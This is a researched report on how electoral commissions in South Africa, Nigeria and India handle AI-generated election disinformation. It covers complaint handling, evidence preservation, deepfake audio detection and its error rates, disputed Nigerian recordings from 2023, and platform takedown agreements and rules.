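Complaint reviewers and social media monitors can also miss content because of its language. South Africa has 12 official languages, and a voice note in Xitsonga needs a reviewer who understands Xitsonga well enough to catch a joke or a threat. A pool of volunteers may not include one when needed. Keyword searches can miss content too, because they find only the words and spellings that somebody thought to enter. Media Monitoring Africa broke down its 2024 complaints by platform but not by language, so the size of this gap is unknown.

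Complaint systems are also more likely to catch falsehoods that reach large audiences. If one person in 10,000 who sees a fake reports it, a fake that reaches 2 million people would produce about 200 complaints. One that reaches 5,000 voters in a single ward would probably produce none, although it could matter more to the result there. In February 2026 the commission's chair, Mosotho Moepya, warned of a shift from national falsehoods to "ward-specific deceptions" made with generative AI, SAnews reported. Real411 is poorly suited to detecting these unless it has spotters in the wards.

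Rival parties have good reason to complain about each other. In the 2019 pilot, some complaints were about the tone of parties' messages, which was unpleasant but not disinformation. The 2026 code required parties and candidates to report online disinformation to Real411, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). Moxii Africa's *Election Watch* also announced Party Watch, a tool that party representatives could use to flag possible breaches of the code.

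Parties watch each other closely and can find fakes that officials would miss. But a party with a large social media team can submit many more complaints than an independent candidate, and every weak complaint takes up reviewers' time. If reviewers dealt first with the posts that drew the most complaints, a party could get its own complaints reviewed sooner by filing more of them. Reviewers would do better to rank posts by likely harm and the time left before voting, and to record whether a complainant is acting for a party. Publishing the reasons for decisions also lets outsiders check whether reviewers treated similar posts from different parties alike.

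### What to record when a complaint arrives

A party that loses a case can challenge the evidence, and the original post may be gone by then. The official who receives a complaint therefore needs to save the evidence immediately, before anyone checks whether the file is synthetic.

| What to save | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| A copy of the file, as close to the original as possible | The poster may delete it, and forwarding can compress a file and remove details that an examiner needs |
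| The exact web address of the post | A platform or court can identify the post, which a link to the account's main page does not allow |
| The time of posting, of the complaint, of the copy and of any notice to the party | Deadlines for removal or correction depend on these times |
| The account's name and its permanent ID number, where the platform shows one | The owner can change the name or sell the account |

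A screenshot alone is weak evidence, because anyone can edit one. Officials can make a saved file stronger evidence by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. India's evidence law, in force since July 2024, calls for a certificate that includes the hash when someone presents an electronic record in court. South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 requires courts to consider how reliably people stored a digital message, whether they kept it intact and how they identified its sender.

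The time at which a party is notified of a complaint can decide a case by itself. Suppose a voter complained about a party's video at 8 p.m. on Monday 2 November 2026, but nobody told the party until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The party could say it learned of the falsehood only then, so its 36 hours to publish a correction would end at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, just as the polls closed. If the commission had no record of the notice, the party could claim that it learned even later.

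A WhatsApp voice note has no web address, so the official has to record which number sent it, in which group and who handed it over, and ask whether the complainant would testify. Some will refuse, particularly if the sender is a relative or the local party organiser.

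## Telling whether a recording is synthetic

In 2023 and 2024, few electoral commissions seem to have had staff who could tell whether a recording was genuine, so journalists, fact-checkers and outside laboratories did most of the checking.

### What surveys asked commissions

Surveys of electoral commissions have mostly covered the commissions' own use of AI, but knowing how to use a chatbot does not help an official tell whether a leaked phone call is fake.

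Yiaga Africa surveyed commissions in 22 African countries. In his 2024 commentary for International IDEA, Samson Itodo gave an example from each of four. South Africa used AI to manage its voter register, Eswatini to run a chatbot, Madagascar to authenticate voters and Nigeria to detect cyber threats. He wrote that more commissions went without AI than used it, but gave no percentages.

International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* describes a separate survey of commissions in Africa, the Asia-Pacific and the Balkans. Some said they used AI for voter education in several languages, voter authentication, social media monitoring and managing results. Social media monitoring is the closest of these to detecting synthetic recordings, but finding a post about an election does not establish whether the voice in it is cloned.

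International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* gives the most specific figures, from the institute's five workshops in Malaysia, Albania, South Africa, Panama and Senegal in 2024 and 2025. Nearly half of the participants rated their understanding of AI as low, a third of the organisations already used it in election work, and fewer than one in five respondents said their organisation had an ethical or human rights review for new technology.

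| Exercise | Who answered | What they answered about | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiaga Africa survey | Commissions in 22 African countries | Their own use of AI | None |
| International IDEA survey | Commissions in three regions | Their own use of AI | None |
| International IDEA workshops | Commission staff and civil society groups | Understanding, use and ethical review of AI | Nearly half, a third, under a fifth |

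The workshop figures do not give the share of commissions that use AI, because they mix commissions with civil society groups, and some count people while others count organisations. Officials may also not know whether they use AI. Participants at a workshop in Accra said that many officials did not know what AI includes and wrongly believed that they did not use it, while some commissions without an AI policy hesitated to admit using it (Musoni, 2024, *Artificial intelligence for electoral administration and management*).

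None of these exercises measured how many commissions can test a suspect recording. The nearest evidence is from the Johannesburg workshop, where many commissions felt ill-equipped to respond to AI, especially when outsiders used it to influence an election. This is only a self-assessment from a discussion, but it is consistent with who did the checking in the cases below.

### How to check a recording

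A commission can often tell that a recording's claim is false without examining the sound. If a cloned voice of its chair announces that voting has moved to Monday, the commission already knows the announcement is false. Detection matters when the truth depends on whether a particular person spoke the words, as with a leaked call in which a candidate plans a fraud.

A checker usually starts by finding the earliest copy, asking whoever posted it where it came from, and asking the people on the recording whether the conversation took place. For video, a search for matching images may turn up the original clip with different sound, so the checker doesn't need detection software. A leaked phone call often has no original to find, and whoever has the recording may refuse to come forward.

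The checker can then compare the recording with the person's known speech. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, did this in December 2024 with a video posted four days before Ghana's election. The video supposedly contained a secret recording of Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia, a presidential candidate, calling Ghanaians gullible. PolitiFact found that the audio did not match his natural way of speaking. Such comparisons work well against clumsy fakes, but people also sound different when they are tired, angry or on a bad line.

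Software can also compare two voices and give a similarity score. In March 2023, Nigeria's TheCable ran this test on a clip that supposedly featured former president Olusegun Obasanjo. Olagunju (2023) judged it doctored because none of the voices reached an 80% match. A low score can expose an impersonator, but a high score is poor evidence that a recording is genuine, because voice clones are built to sound like their targets.

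Detection software looks for small irregularities that speech generators leave in a file and estimates the probability that the file is synthetic. It is fast because it needs no sample of the real speaker. Some generators add a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, that matching software can read. A watermark is strong evidence that a file came from that company's tools, but its absence proves very little because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

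A forensic expert combines these methods and examines the file for edits, breaks in the background noise and signs of repeated compression, which is slow work. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* quotes a fact-checker who warned that even voice samples and skill in spectral analysis (reading the frequencies in a sound) do not guarantee an accurate result, and that there are many ways to fake audio without AI. A detector trained on synthetic speech could therefore miss a fake made by a good mimic or spliced together from real sentences.

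| Step | What it can establish | Who did it in these elections |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the source | Where the recording first appeared and who vouches for it | Fact-checkers and reporters |
| Comparing with known speech | Whether the voice or manner is clearly wrong | PolitiFact in Ghana, TheCable in Nigeria |
| Running detection software | A probability that AI made the sound | Fact-checkers, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit |
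| Asking a forensic expert | A reasoned opinion, sometimes "inconclusive" | Laboratories, through the unit in India or WITNESS |

India's commission left the technical examination of recordings to others in 2024. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which a coalition of Indian fact-checkers and media groups launched that March with Meta's support, accepted audio and video from the public through a WhatsApp number. Its staff checked files with several detection tools and sent difficult cases to forensic specialists. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects fact-checkers and journalists with volunteer experts around the world. Neither service can compel a party or platform to act on its opinion.

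Commissions have an advantage at the first step when the recording concerns their own staff. INEC can ask a returning officer whether a call took place and check the officer's phone records and whereabouts, which no laboratory can do. But a commission that has been accused is then investigating itself.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors do far better on clean test recordings than on files that people have compressed and forwarded. The ASVspoof research contests measure the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes and wrongly flag genuine recordings at the same rate. In 2019, the best system had an equal error rate of about 0.2% on clean, studio-quality speech. In 2021, the organisers added a task with audio compressed in formats that websites commonly use and speech from generators new to the systems, and the best equal error rate was about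 16%.

Nicolas Müller and colleagues reported a similar drop in 2022. They rebuilt 12 published detection systems and tried them on recordings of politicians and other public figures collected from the internet. Some systems' error rates were up to ten times higher than on the standard test data.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by researchers at the American non-profit TrueMedia, is the test closest to a commission's work. It uses material that people circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites in 52 languages and including 56 hours of audio. Open-source audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine files, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, and the best was about 89% accurate on audio, but the researchers still judged them less reliable than human forensic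 analysts. The fakes in the test are now two years old, and speech generators have improved a good deal since then.

There is much less evidence for African and South Asian languages, because most training data is in English. IndicSynth, which introduced a collection of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages in 2025, began to fill the gap for India and found that existing detectors did poorly on it. Published tests in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin are hard to find. WIRED reported in 2024 that detection tools also do poorly on the low-quality recordings that cheap phones produce, which matters in most of the countries covered here. International IDEA's account of the Johannesburg workshop warns more generally that election technology that does well in tests may fail in places with many languages and few resources.

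Nigerian developers have started building local fact-checking tools, but detection of synthetic media lags behind. FactCheckAfrica's MyAIFactChecker checks written claims and can analyse news in Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili, but TechCabal's *Road to 2027* reported in 2025 that it could not verify deepfake audio, images or video. Fatimah Quadri of The FactCheckHub told TechCabal that Nigerian fact-checkers most often use Hive Moderation and Illuminarty, both developed abroad.

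Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the recordings it flags when few of those it examines are synthetic. Suppose people report 1,000 clips to a commission and 50 of them are synthetic. That 5% share is close to the 4.7% of BOOM's Indian election fact-checks that involved AI in 2024. A tool that detects 80% of the synthetic clips flags 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 genuine clips, it adds 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

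| Procedure | Synthetic clips flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| A tool that detects all 50 fakes but has the same false alarms | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| A tool that detects 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 40 | About 10 | 81% |
| Staff first narrow the pile to 100 clips, 40 of them synthetic | 32 | 6 | 84% |

The table shows that reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few fakes. In the final row, staff check sources before using the original tool, and this does as well as using a much better tool on every clip. Staff wrongly rule out 10 synthetic clips when checking sources and the tool misses another eight, so this procedure finds 32 of the 50. A commission may well prefer missing some fakes to announcing a wrong finding.

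Requiring two tools to agree is another option. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 32 synthetic clips and only about 10 genuine ones. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, for example on noisy calls, so the real gain would be smaller.

A clip that the tool does not flag may still be synthetic. In the example, 10 of the 865 unflagged clips are. Kingsley Owadara, who founded the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics, told TechCabal that no detector is fully reliable and that checkers should add human review and publish how confident they are. Checkers need to be able to give a verdict of "inconclusive", even though neither side in a campaign will want it.

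### Three recordings from Nigeria's 2023 election

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, a recording spread in which three voices discussed rigging the vote. The voices resembled those of Atiku Abubakar, the candidate of the opposition People's Democratic Party (PDP), and two governors, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa and Aminu Tambuwal of Sokoto State. According to CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*, people sharing the recording claimed that the three men planned to "interface" with INEC, the electoral commission.

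The campaign called the clip fake the same day and said it had warned a week earlier that propaganda would increase (Leadership, 2023). TheCable also published a fact-check that day (Shibayan, 2023, *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*) and, like CDD, concluded that the clip was doctored. TechCabal reported that fact-checkers found unnatural features in the voices that suggested AI. "Doctored" is the safer description because it applies whether someone used a voice clone or some other method.

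The Institute for Security and Technology asked Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian journalist who campaigns against misinformation, why people believed a clip whose dialogue sounded like a film with stock villains. She answered that it confirmed what many already thought, since Nigerian politicians have rigged elections before. Better detection software would not have changed that expectation.

INEC does not appear to have published any technical finding on the recording. It had no unit to analyse such recordings, and voting was less than a day away. INEC could have said whether its officials had contact with the three men, but the clip implicated the commission itself, so voters who believed it would have discounted a denial. INEC lost more credibility on election day, when a configuration error stopped presidential results from uploading to its public results portal.

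The news site People's Gazette published the most contested recording on 1 April, after the election. In the phone call, voices resembling Peter Obi, the Labour Party candidate, and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of one of Nigeria's largest churches, discussed winning Christian votes. The voice attributed to Obi called the election "a religious war". Obi had come third and was challenging the result in court. By 10 April the audio had more than 10.3 million views on Twitter, according to BusinessDay.

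Obi's campaign contradicted itself about whether the call was real. Kenneth Okonkwo, a campaign spokesman, defended it as a private conversation in which Obi asked the bishop to pass on a message. Another spokesperson, Ndi Kato, called it doctored, and the campaign's media office described it as a deepfake and distanced itself from Okonkwo's statement. According to *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation*, by the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, many doubters took Okonkwo's defence as confirmation that the call was real. Obi himself said the call was fake. Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anyone, which did not directly settle whether the call took place.

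PRNigeria, a news service that also distributes press releases, published the most detailed check. It concluded that the call was "to a very large extent" factual (PRNigeria, 2023), but each piece of evidence it used has a weakness.

| PRNigeria's evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| The voices scored 93% for Obi and 84% for Oyedepo against known recordings | A good voice clone would also score highly |
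| Deepware, a detection tool, found no sign of AI | Its makers built it mainly for altered faces in video, and The ICIR noted doubts about how well it works |
| Three unnamed voice experts considered the voices genuine | Nobody could examine their methods, and one worked for an intelligence service |
| The voice said it was in Onitsha, where Obi had announced his arrival on 23 February | The announcement was public, so a forger could have used it |
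| Oyedepo's voice mentioned a talk of his that did exist | The talk was public too |

This evidence makes it more likely that the call was real, because a forger would have needed to get several details right, but it falls well short of proof. Details that only the two men could have known would have been much stronger evidence, as would the original file or phone company records of the call. Neither PRNigeria nor The ICIR reported having any of these, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the recording. The intelligence service expert was also unlikely to persuade Obi's supporters, who were accusing the governing party of stealing the election.

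TheCable and PRNigeria used similar tests on different clips and reached opposite verdicts. TheCable treated anything below an 80% match as doctored, while PRNigeria took an 84% match as evidence that the voice was genuine. The two may have used different software, so their scores may not be comparable, and neither published an error rate for phone recordings. An 80% cutoff could reject a genuine call made on a poor line or accept a clone.

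### How doubt helps a liar

A politician can benefit from calling a genuine recording a deepfake without proving it, as long as voters still doubt the recording when they vote. This benefit is called the liar's dividend.

The Obi recording shows how a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, but it does not prove that anyone did. If the call was genuine, the deepfake claim gave Obi's campaign a defence that would have sounded far-fetched a few years earlier. If it was fake, the campaign was telling the truth. Observers could not tell which. In the first hours, they could not tell whether Atiku's denial was true either, though fact-checkers soon supported it. This uncertainty also harms honest politicians, because listeners cannot distinguish a true denial from a false one by how it sounds.

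In April 2023 two clips circulated in India in which a voice resembling that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, Tamil Nadu's finance minister, accused relatives of his own party's leader of corruption. He called the clips fabricated. The news site Rest of World had experts examine them, including specialists it reached through WITNESS. They agreed that the second clip was authentic but could not determine whether the first, which was shorter and noisier, was real. The chief minister moved Rajan to a different ministry within weeks, despite his denial.

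Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. When the scandal was reported in text, this raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, but it had little effect when there was video. A leaked phone call falls between text and video, and the result may differ in Nigeria, where voters have other reasons to distrust politicians and the press.

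A commission can make this problem worse by publishing every flag as a finding. In the example of 1,000 clips, it would declare 95 genuine recordings fake, and each of the people in them could then cite an official ruling, which would be far more persuasive than a spokesperson's denial. A commission should treat a flag as a reason to look further, and should never announce that a damaging recording is fake based on a detector alone.

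A rule against dismissing real recordings as AI-generated, like the one in South Africa's draft Disinformation Code, works only if somebody can show that the recording is real. Detectors don't help much, because they can also find no sign of AI in a fake. Confirming that a recording is genuine usually takes a witness, an original file or phone records.

### What INEC's AI Division could show by November 2026

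INEC announced its AI Division on 22 May 2025. Sam Olumekun, a national commissioner, said that conferences with other African commissions had raised concern about AI being used to spread fake news and interest in its benefits. The aims he listed were mostly administrative, such as coordinating technology spending, planning the distribution of materials, analysing risks and automating services for voters, according to TheCable's *INEC creates AI unit to enhance electoral processes, tackle fake news*. He did not mention examining recordings.

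Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, a case study that International IDEA wrote in about March 2026 from internal documents and interviews with commission staff, gives the fullest description of the division. The division advises the whole commission and drafts proposals for AI tools. A committee on technology and the voter register reviews these proposals before the full commission decides. INEC has also proposed an ethics committee with members from civil society. Under a roadmap for 2025 to 2027, the division would grow and be able to build its own tools instead of buying them. INEC does not appear to have published how many people work in the division.

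| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric matching | Finding duplicate voter registrations | In use since before the division existed |
| Results checks | Comparing typed figures with the paper result sheets | INEC's statements in autumn 2026 conflict |
| AskINEC | Answering voters' questions from approved documents | Demonstration version in early 2026 |
| Disinformation Detection Platform | Scanning social media and news for false claims | In development in early 2026 |
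| ChatGPT | Countering disinformation | INEC said in November 2026 that it had begun using it |

The Disinformation Detection Platform is the tool most relevant to fake recordings. Its planned features would scan posts as they appear, flag suspicious ones, alert fact-checkers and election observers, and report trends to senior staff. These would help INEC find a suspect clip and pass it on quickly, but none would test whether the voice in it is synthetic. Fact-checkers would still have to judge that.

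The Nigerian Observer's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit, Deploys ChatGPT to Tackle Election Disinformation* (2026) reported the use of ChatGPT on 2 November. A chatbot can compare a claim with official documents or draft a reply in several languages. But its answer would be weak evidence that a recording is fake unless INEC had tested it on recordings of known origin, and the commission does not appear to have published any such test.

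INEC's announcements do not make clear what AI it was using. On 25 September 2026 Innocent (2026), in *2027*, reported that the commission had begun deploying AI to find discrepancies in results. On 6 October the chairman, Joash Amupitan, said that staff were still building such tools into the verification process, according to Babalola (2026), in *2027*. On 22 October the commission's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, described checking figures before transmission as a proposed use, according to Agbo (2026), in *2027*. The policy meant to govern the use of AI was also not final in mid-October, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

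Photographs that appeared to be AI-generated turned up in INEC's preliminary voter register for Etsako West, in Edo State. *AI can strengthen democracy, not threaten it* (Innocent, 2026) reports that INEC acknowledged the records and opened an investigation, and that Bayode linked some of the images to registration officers with access to the system. INEC planned to clean the register before certifying a final version, but the images had already got through registration. Biometric matching would not necessarily stop them, because it looks for the same face or fingerprints appearing twice, and an invented face may match nobody.

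On 25 November, 52 days before the presidential election, Amupitan's press secretary told a summit in Abuja that INEC was strengthening its capacity to detect deepfakes, synthetic voices and fabricated videos, according to that day's report in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The speech as reported named no detection tool, no recording that the division had examined and no error rate. A week later, Amupitan warned journalists about cloned voices and asked the media to amplify accurate information, according to *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts* (Suleiman, 2026). The commission understood the threat but had shown no evidence that it could tell a cloned voice from a real one.

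Nigeria had already had another disputed recording by then. In May 2026 the social media commentator known as VeryDarkMan circulated audio attributed to President Bola Tinubu, and the Presidency threatened legal action, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026). This entry in a database of AI incidents classes the audio as AI-generated. The Presidency was not a neutral judge of a recording of the president, so a finding from an independent examiner would have been more useful to the public, even if it had only confirmed the denial.

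The outside help available was also unfinished. In October 2026 Yiaga Africa gave the Election GPT team 13 million naira for a proposed tool to verify election observers' reports. The tool's planned media detection feature would flag suspect material for human review and depends on connecting to TrueMedia, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria's INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). TrueMedia closed its public service in January 2025 and released its code, so the team would probably have to run and update the detectors itself. There was no announcement that INEC had adopted the tool.

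INEC's technology policy, in force since September 2025, requires testing and human verification for AI used in accrediting voters, monitoring elections and collating results. The commission must approve a report on a pilot before it uses a tool nationwide. A similar pilot for detection tools would be fairly cheap. Staff could record 100 genuine phone calls in English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin, clone the same speakers' voices, send every file through WhatsApp and run the detectors on them.

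Even testing a detector on 100 genuine calls would give only a rough estimate of its false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 10 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. If 50 of 1,000 reported clips were fake and the tool detected 80% of the fakes, between about 20% and 46% of its flags would be correct. That range is wide, but it would be enough for INEC to conclude that it could not announce a finding from the software alone and needed an agreement with a forensic laboratory before January.

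## Getting platforms to remove or label content

An electoral commission cannot itself delete a recording it has found to be fake. A party may take the recording off its own page, but an anonymous account has little reason to, and then only the platform can act. South Africa's commission asks platforms for help under a voluntary agreement. India's election commission and government can order platforms to block a post, and since February 2026 the deadline for complying has been three hours.

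### South Africa's voluntary agreement

Google, Meta and TikTok signed a Framework of Cooperation with South Africa's commission and Media Monitoring Africa in July 2023, almost 11 months before the national election. The commission had worked with platforms during the two previous general elections, but SAnews' *IEC partners with social media giants* (2023) reported that this was their first signed framework.

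Most of the promises concern process. The companies agreed to cooperate in good faith during the election period, join a working group, help with voter awareness campaigns, and train parties and candidates. They also agreed to work with the Real411 complaints service and PADRE, a public library of political advertisements. The framework does not require platforms to share confidential user data, so it does not help the commission identify who runs an anonymous account.

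When a complaint to Real411 looks well founded, the commission can refer the post to the platform, which is expected to acknowledge the referral and process it quickly. The companies promised extra resources to prioritize the commission's referrals. The platform then applies its own policies and may remove the post, attach a warning to it, make it harder to find or leave it alone.

A post can therefore break South African law and stay online. For the 2024 election, Meta planned to remove misinformation that could lead to violence or was intended to stop people voting. Fact-checkers could rate other posts, and Meta would label any they found false and show them to fewer people. This policy would have required Meta to remove a cloned voice announcing the wrong voting day. A fake recording of a candidate confessing to bribery would probably have stayed up with a label, although it more clearly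 breaches the ban on false election information.

The partners renewed the agreement in October 2026, about two weeks before the municipal vote, and Microsoft joined. The terms hardly changed, apart from a reference to the new Disinformation Code. The commission's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, said that direct access to the platforms would enable "instantaneous remedial action", SAnews reported. Under the published terms, however, platforms are only expected to process referrals "swiftly". Neither the commission nor the companies appear to have published response times for 2024 or 2026. The commission could calculate them from records of when it referred each post, when the platform acknowledged the referral and when the platform acted.

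X signed neither version of the framework. Dass, Hendricks and Robertson of the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public-interest law organisation, suggest that this reflects its owner Elon Musk's opposition to content moderation. Their paper, *Framework Agreement between Big Tech Corporations, Electoral Bodies, and Media Monitoring Corporations*, also points out that the framework is not legally binding and sets no clear consequences for companies that break their promises.

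X did not sign the framework, which left a large gap because X and WhatsApp together accounted for nearly three-quarters of Real411 complaints in 2024. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, signed, but it cannot read encrypted messages, so the framework gave the commission little help with either service.

### Wider pledges

X did sign a broader pledge on 16 February 2024, when it joined Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and 14 other companies in the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, announced at the Munich Security Conference. Bangladesh and Pakistan had already voted. The accord covered realistic AI fakes of candidates and election officials, and AI-generated content that gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The companies promised to work on detecting such material and tracing its origin, and to respond to it on their services.

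The accord left each company to decide how to do this. It set no deadlines and gave commissions no way to refer posts to the companies, so a commission in Accra or Colombo could not have used it to get a particular video removed. TikTok included the pledge in its plan for South Africa's 2024 election, along with its own rules requiring users to label realistic AI-generated content and banning AI fakes of public figures endorsing a political view.

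The Association of African Election Authorities, to which commissions across the continent belong, launched principles and guidelines on digital and social media in elections in early 2024. They advise commissions, governments, parties and platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but a commission with little influence over a foreign company can cite them when it asks for a contact person or an agreement like South Africa's. Platforms give more attention to large markets, and shared requests are one of the few ways small commissions can reduce that disadvantage.

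### Independent tests of platforms

Campaign groups tested several platforms by submitting advertisements that broke the platforms' rules to see whether reviewers approved them. The groups withdrew the advertisements before publication, so no voters saw them.

| When and where | Platforms | What the testers submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, South Africa | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 10 xenophobic adverts in English, with Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu versions | Platforms approved all but one, which Facebook rejected in English and Afrikaans |
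| August 2023, South Africa | The same three and X | Adverts attacking women journalists | Platforms approved all of them |
| April 2024, India | YouTube | 48 adverts with election disinformation | YouTube approved all 48 |
| Before the May 2024 vote, South Africa | YouTube, TikTok | 16 election disinformation videos of 15 seconds each | Each approved 15 |
| May 2024, India | Facebook and Instagram | 22 adverts with AI-manipulated images, many inciting hatred of Muslims | Meta approved 14 |

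The LRC ran the South African tests, the first of them with the campaign group Global Witness. Dass and colleagues report that Facebook approved the Xhosa and Zulu versions of the advert it had rejected in English and Afrikaans, which suggests its checks were weaker in Xhosa and Zulu. In India, Global Witness ran the YouTube test with the digital rights group Access Now, and the campaign groups Ekō and India Civil Watch International ran the Meta test.

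The Meta test is the only one in the table designed around AI-generated material. The approved adverts would have broken Meta's rules on hate speech or violence even if they had been made without AI, so the test mainly shows that Meta failed to enforce its ordinary rules.

These tests are good evidence that advance checks on paid content were weak, but they do not measure how platforms treat posts that a commission refers to them. With a referral, the reviewer knows which post to look at and why. Platforms may also catch some adverts after publication, when viewers report them. The June 2023 test took place before South Africa's framework existed, and the first two tests concerned hate speech rather than election falsehoods. The test before the May 2024 vote is the strongest evidence against the signatories, because it used election disinformation on two platforms that had promised to act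 against it.

The LRC also compared the platforms' published election plans with European Union guidelines and voluntary guidelines from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a non-profit that advises election authorities. Its *Analysis of the election plans against international best practices* found that Google mostly relied on existing policies and that Meta's tools were much the same as those it used outside elections. Google required disclosure of synthetic content in election adverts, watermarked its own AI output and limited the election questions its chatbot would answer. But PADRE, the advertising library Google had agreed to support, held no information on adverts from its platforms.

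The reviewers could not judge whether the plans had worked, because no company had published an assessment after the vote. EU guidelines ask very large platforms to carry out and publish such assessments. A similar clause in South Africa's framework would place little burden on the signatories and would not require them to accept the commission's view of any post.

### India's move from a voluntary code to orders

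India also began with a voluntary agreement, the Voluntary Code of Ethics, which platforms including Facebook, Twitter, Google and WhatsApp agreed to with the election commission before the 2019 general election. According to wording that the Indian campaign group Common Cause quoted in a request for official records, platforms would process "valid legal orders" within three hours if they concerned Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act, which bans campaign material during the 48 hours before voting ends. They would act on other orders "expeditiously". The code was therefore mainly a promise about how fast platforms would obey orders, while South Africa's framework leaves the decision to the platform.

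Platforms acted on 909 cases that the commission reported during the 2019 election. Of the 650 that Facebook handled, 555 were political posts or adverts that appeared during the 48-hour silence period, and only 43 were misinformation aimed at voters. The system was built for checking when a post appeared, which takes far less judgment than deciding whether a recording is fake.

The commission issued few formal orders over the next several years. In reply to a Right to Information Act request, it said it had issued 21 takedown orders to Facebook between January 2023 and 19 April 2024, according to a ruling on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Nineteen concerned state elections in 2023 and two the 2024 general election, which had only just started. The commission did not say in its reply how many orders involved AI-generated content.

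X disclosed the Indian election commission's best-known orders of 2024. On 2 and 3 April the commission told X to remove four posts by the YSR Congress Party, the Aam Aadmi Party and the politicians N. Chandrababu Naidu and Samrat Choudhary for breaking the Model Code of Conduct. A week later it warned X that failing to remove them would violate the voluntary code, according to South First's *ECI orders X to take down select posts of political parties* (2024). DW's *X blocks posts in India after election commission order* (2024) reported that the posts included unverified claims about opponents, but the coverage does not describe any of the posts as AI-generated.

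X hid the four posts from users in India for the rest of the election but said it disagreed with the orders, according to The Wire. People outside India could still see them. The Hindu noted that X had not made an Indian order public since April 2023. An order can secure compliance where an agreement does not, since X stayed out of South Africa's framework but complied in India with demands it opposed.

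In 2024, Deccan Herald reported the removal of videos showing India's home minister Amit Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two Bollywood actors. It also reported criminal complaints, but did not identify who had requested the removals. The report called all the videos deepfakes, although fact-checkers found that the Shah video was an edited version of a genuine speech, so a removal order that required proof of AI use would not have covered it.

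### The 2026 rules on labels and removal

India's information technology ministry amended its IT Rules in February 2026. Platforms must now ensure that lawful AI-generated content carries a clear label and traceable metadata, and must use automated or other technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful AI content. They have three hours to remove unlawful material after an official notice, down from 36. The deadline for dealing with complaints about especially sensitive material, such as nudity or impersonation, fell from 24 hours to two, according to a minister's statement in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

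These duties cover posts from anonymous accounts, which the election commission's labelling rule for parties cannot reach. The two-hour limit should also help women candidates targeted with fake nudes, which could spread for most of a day before removal under the old limit.

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes the two main ways Indian authorities can get a post removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order a block on listed grounds such as public order. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose that protection if it ignores an official notice about unlawful content. Authorities send many Section 79 notices through Sahyog, a portal that the home ministry's cybercrime centre runs. X challenged this system, but the Karnataka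 High Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

A platform that doubts a notice has good reason to block the post anyway, because wrongly blocking one post does it almost no harm, while leaving the post up could lose it legal protection in a market of several hundred million users. The shorter, three-hour deadline strengthens this incentive because a lawyer who knows the local language and politics may not be available in time.

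### How many links, and how many involved AI

| Period | What the figure counts | Number | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 general election | Cases that platforms acted on | 909 | Platforms |
| January 2023 to 19 April 2024 | The commission's orders to Facebook | 21 | Election commission |
| 15 March to 19 April 2026 | Posts and links acted on in state elections | Over 11,000 | Election commission |
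| March to July 2026 | Links that all authorities sent to platforms | About 298,000 | Central government |
| January to June 2026 | Items Meta restricted in India | 5.44 million | Meta |

Nobody published the number of AI-generated items in any of these totals. If AI's share of the commission's 11,000 items was between 4.7% (BOOM's figure for India in 2024) and 12% (the fact-checkers' figure for Bangladesh in 2026), about 500 to 1,300 of them would have involved AI. This is only a guess at the scale, because the total covers many kinds of post and includes more than removals.

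The Election Commission of India credits the work to state officials whom governments had designated under the Information Technology Act. The commission had also directed platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of a report.

Over five months, authorities sent platforms 298,000 links, or nearly 2,000 a day. State governments sent 244,000 of them (82%). The headline of Mishra (2026), *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, gives only the states' figure, which can make the total look smaller than it was.

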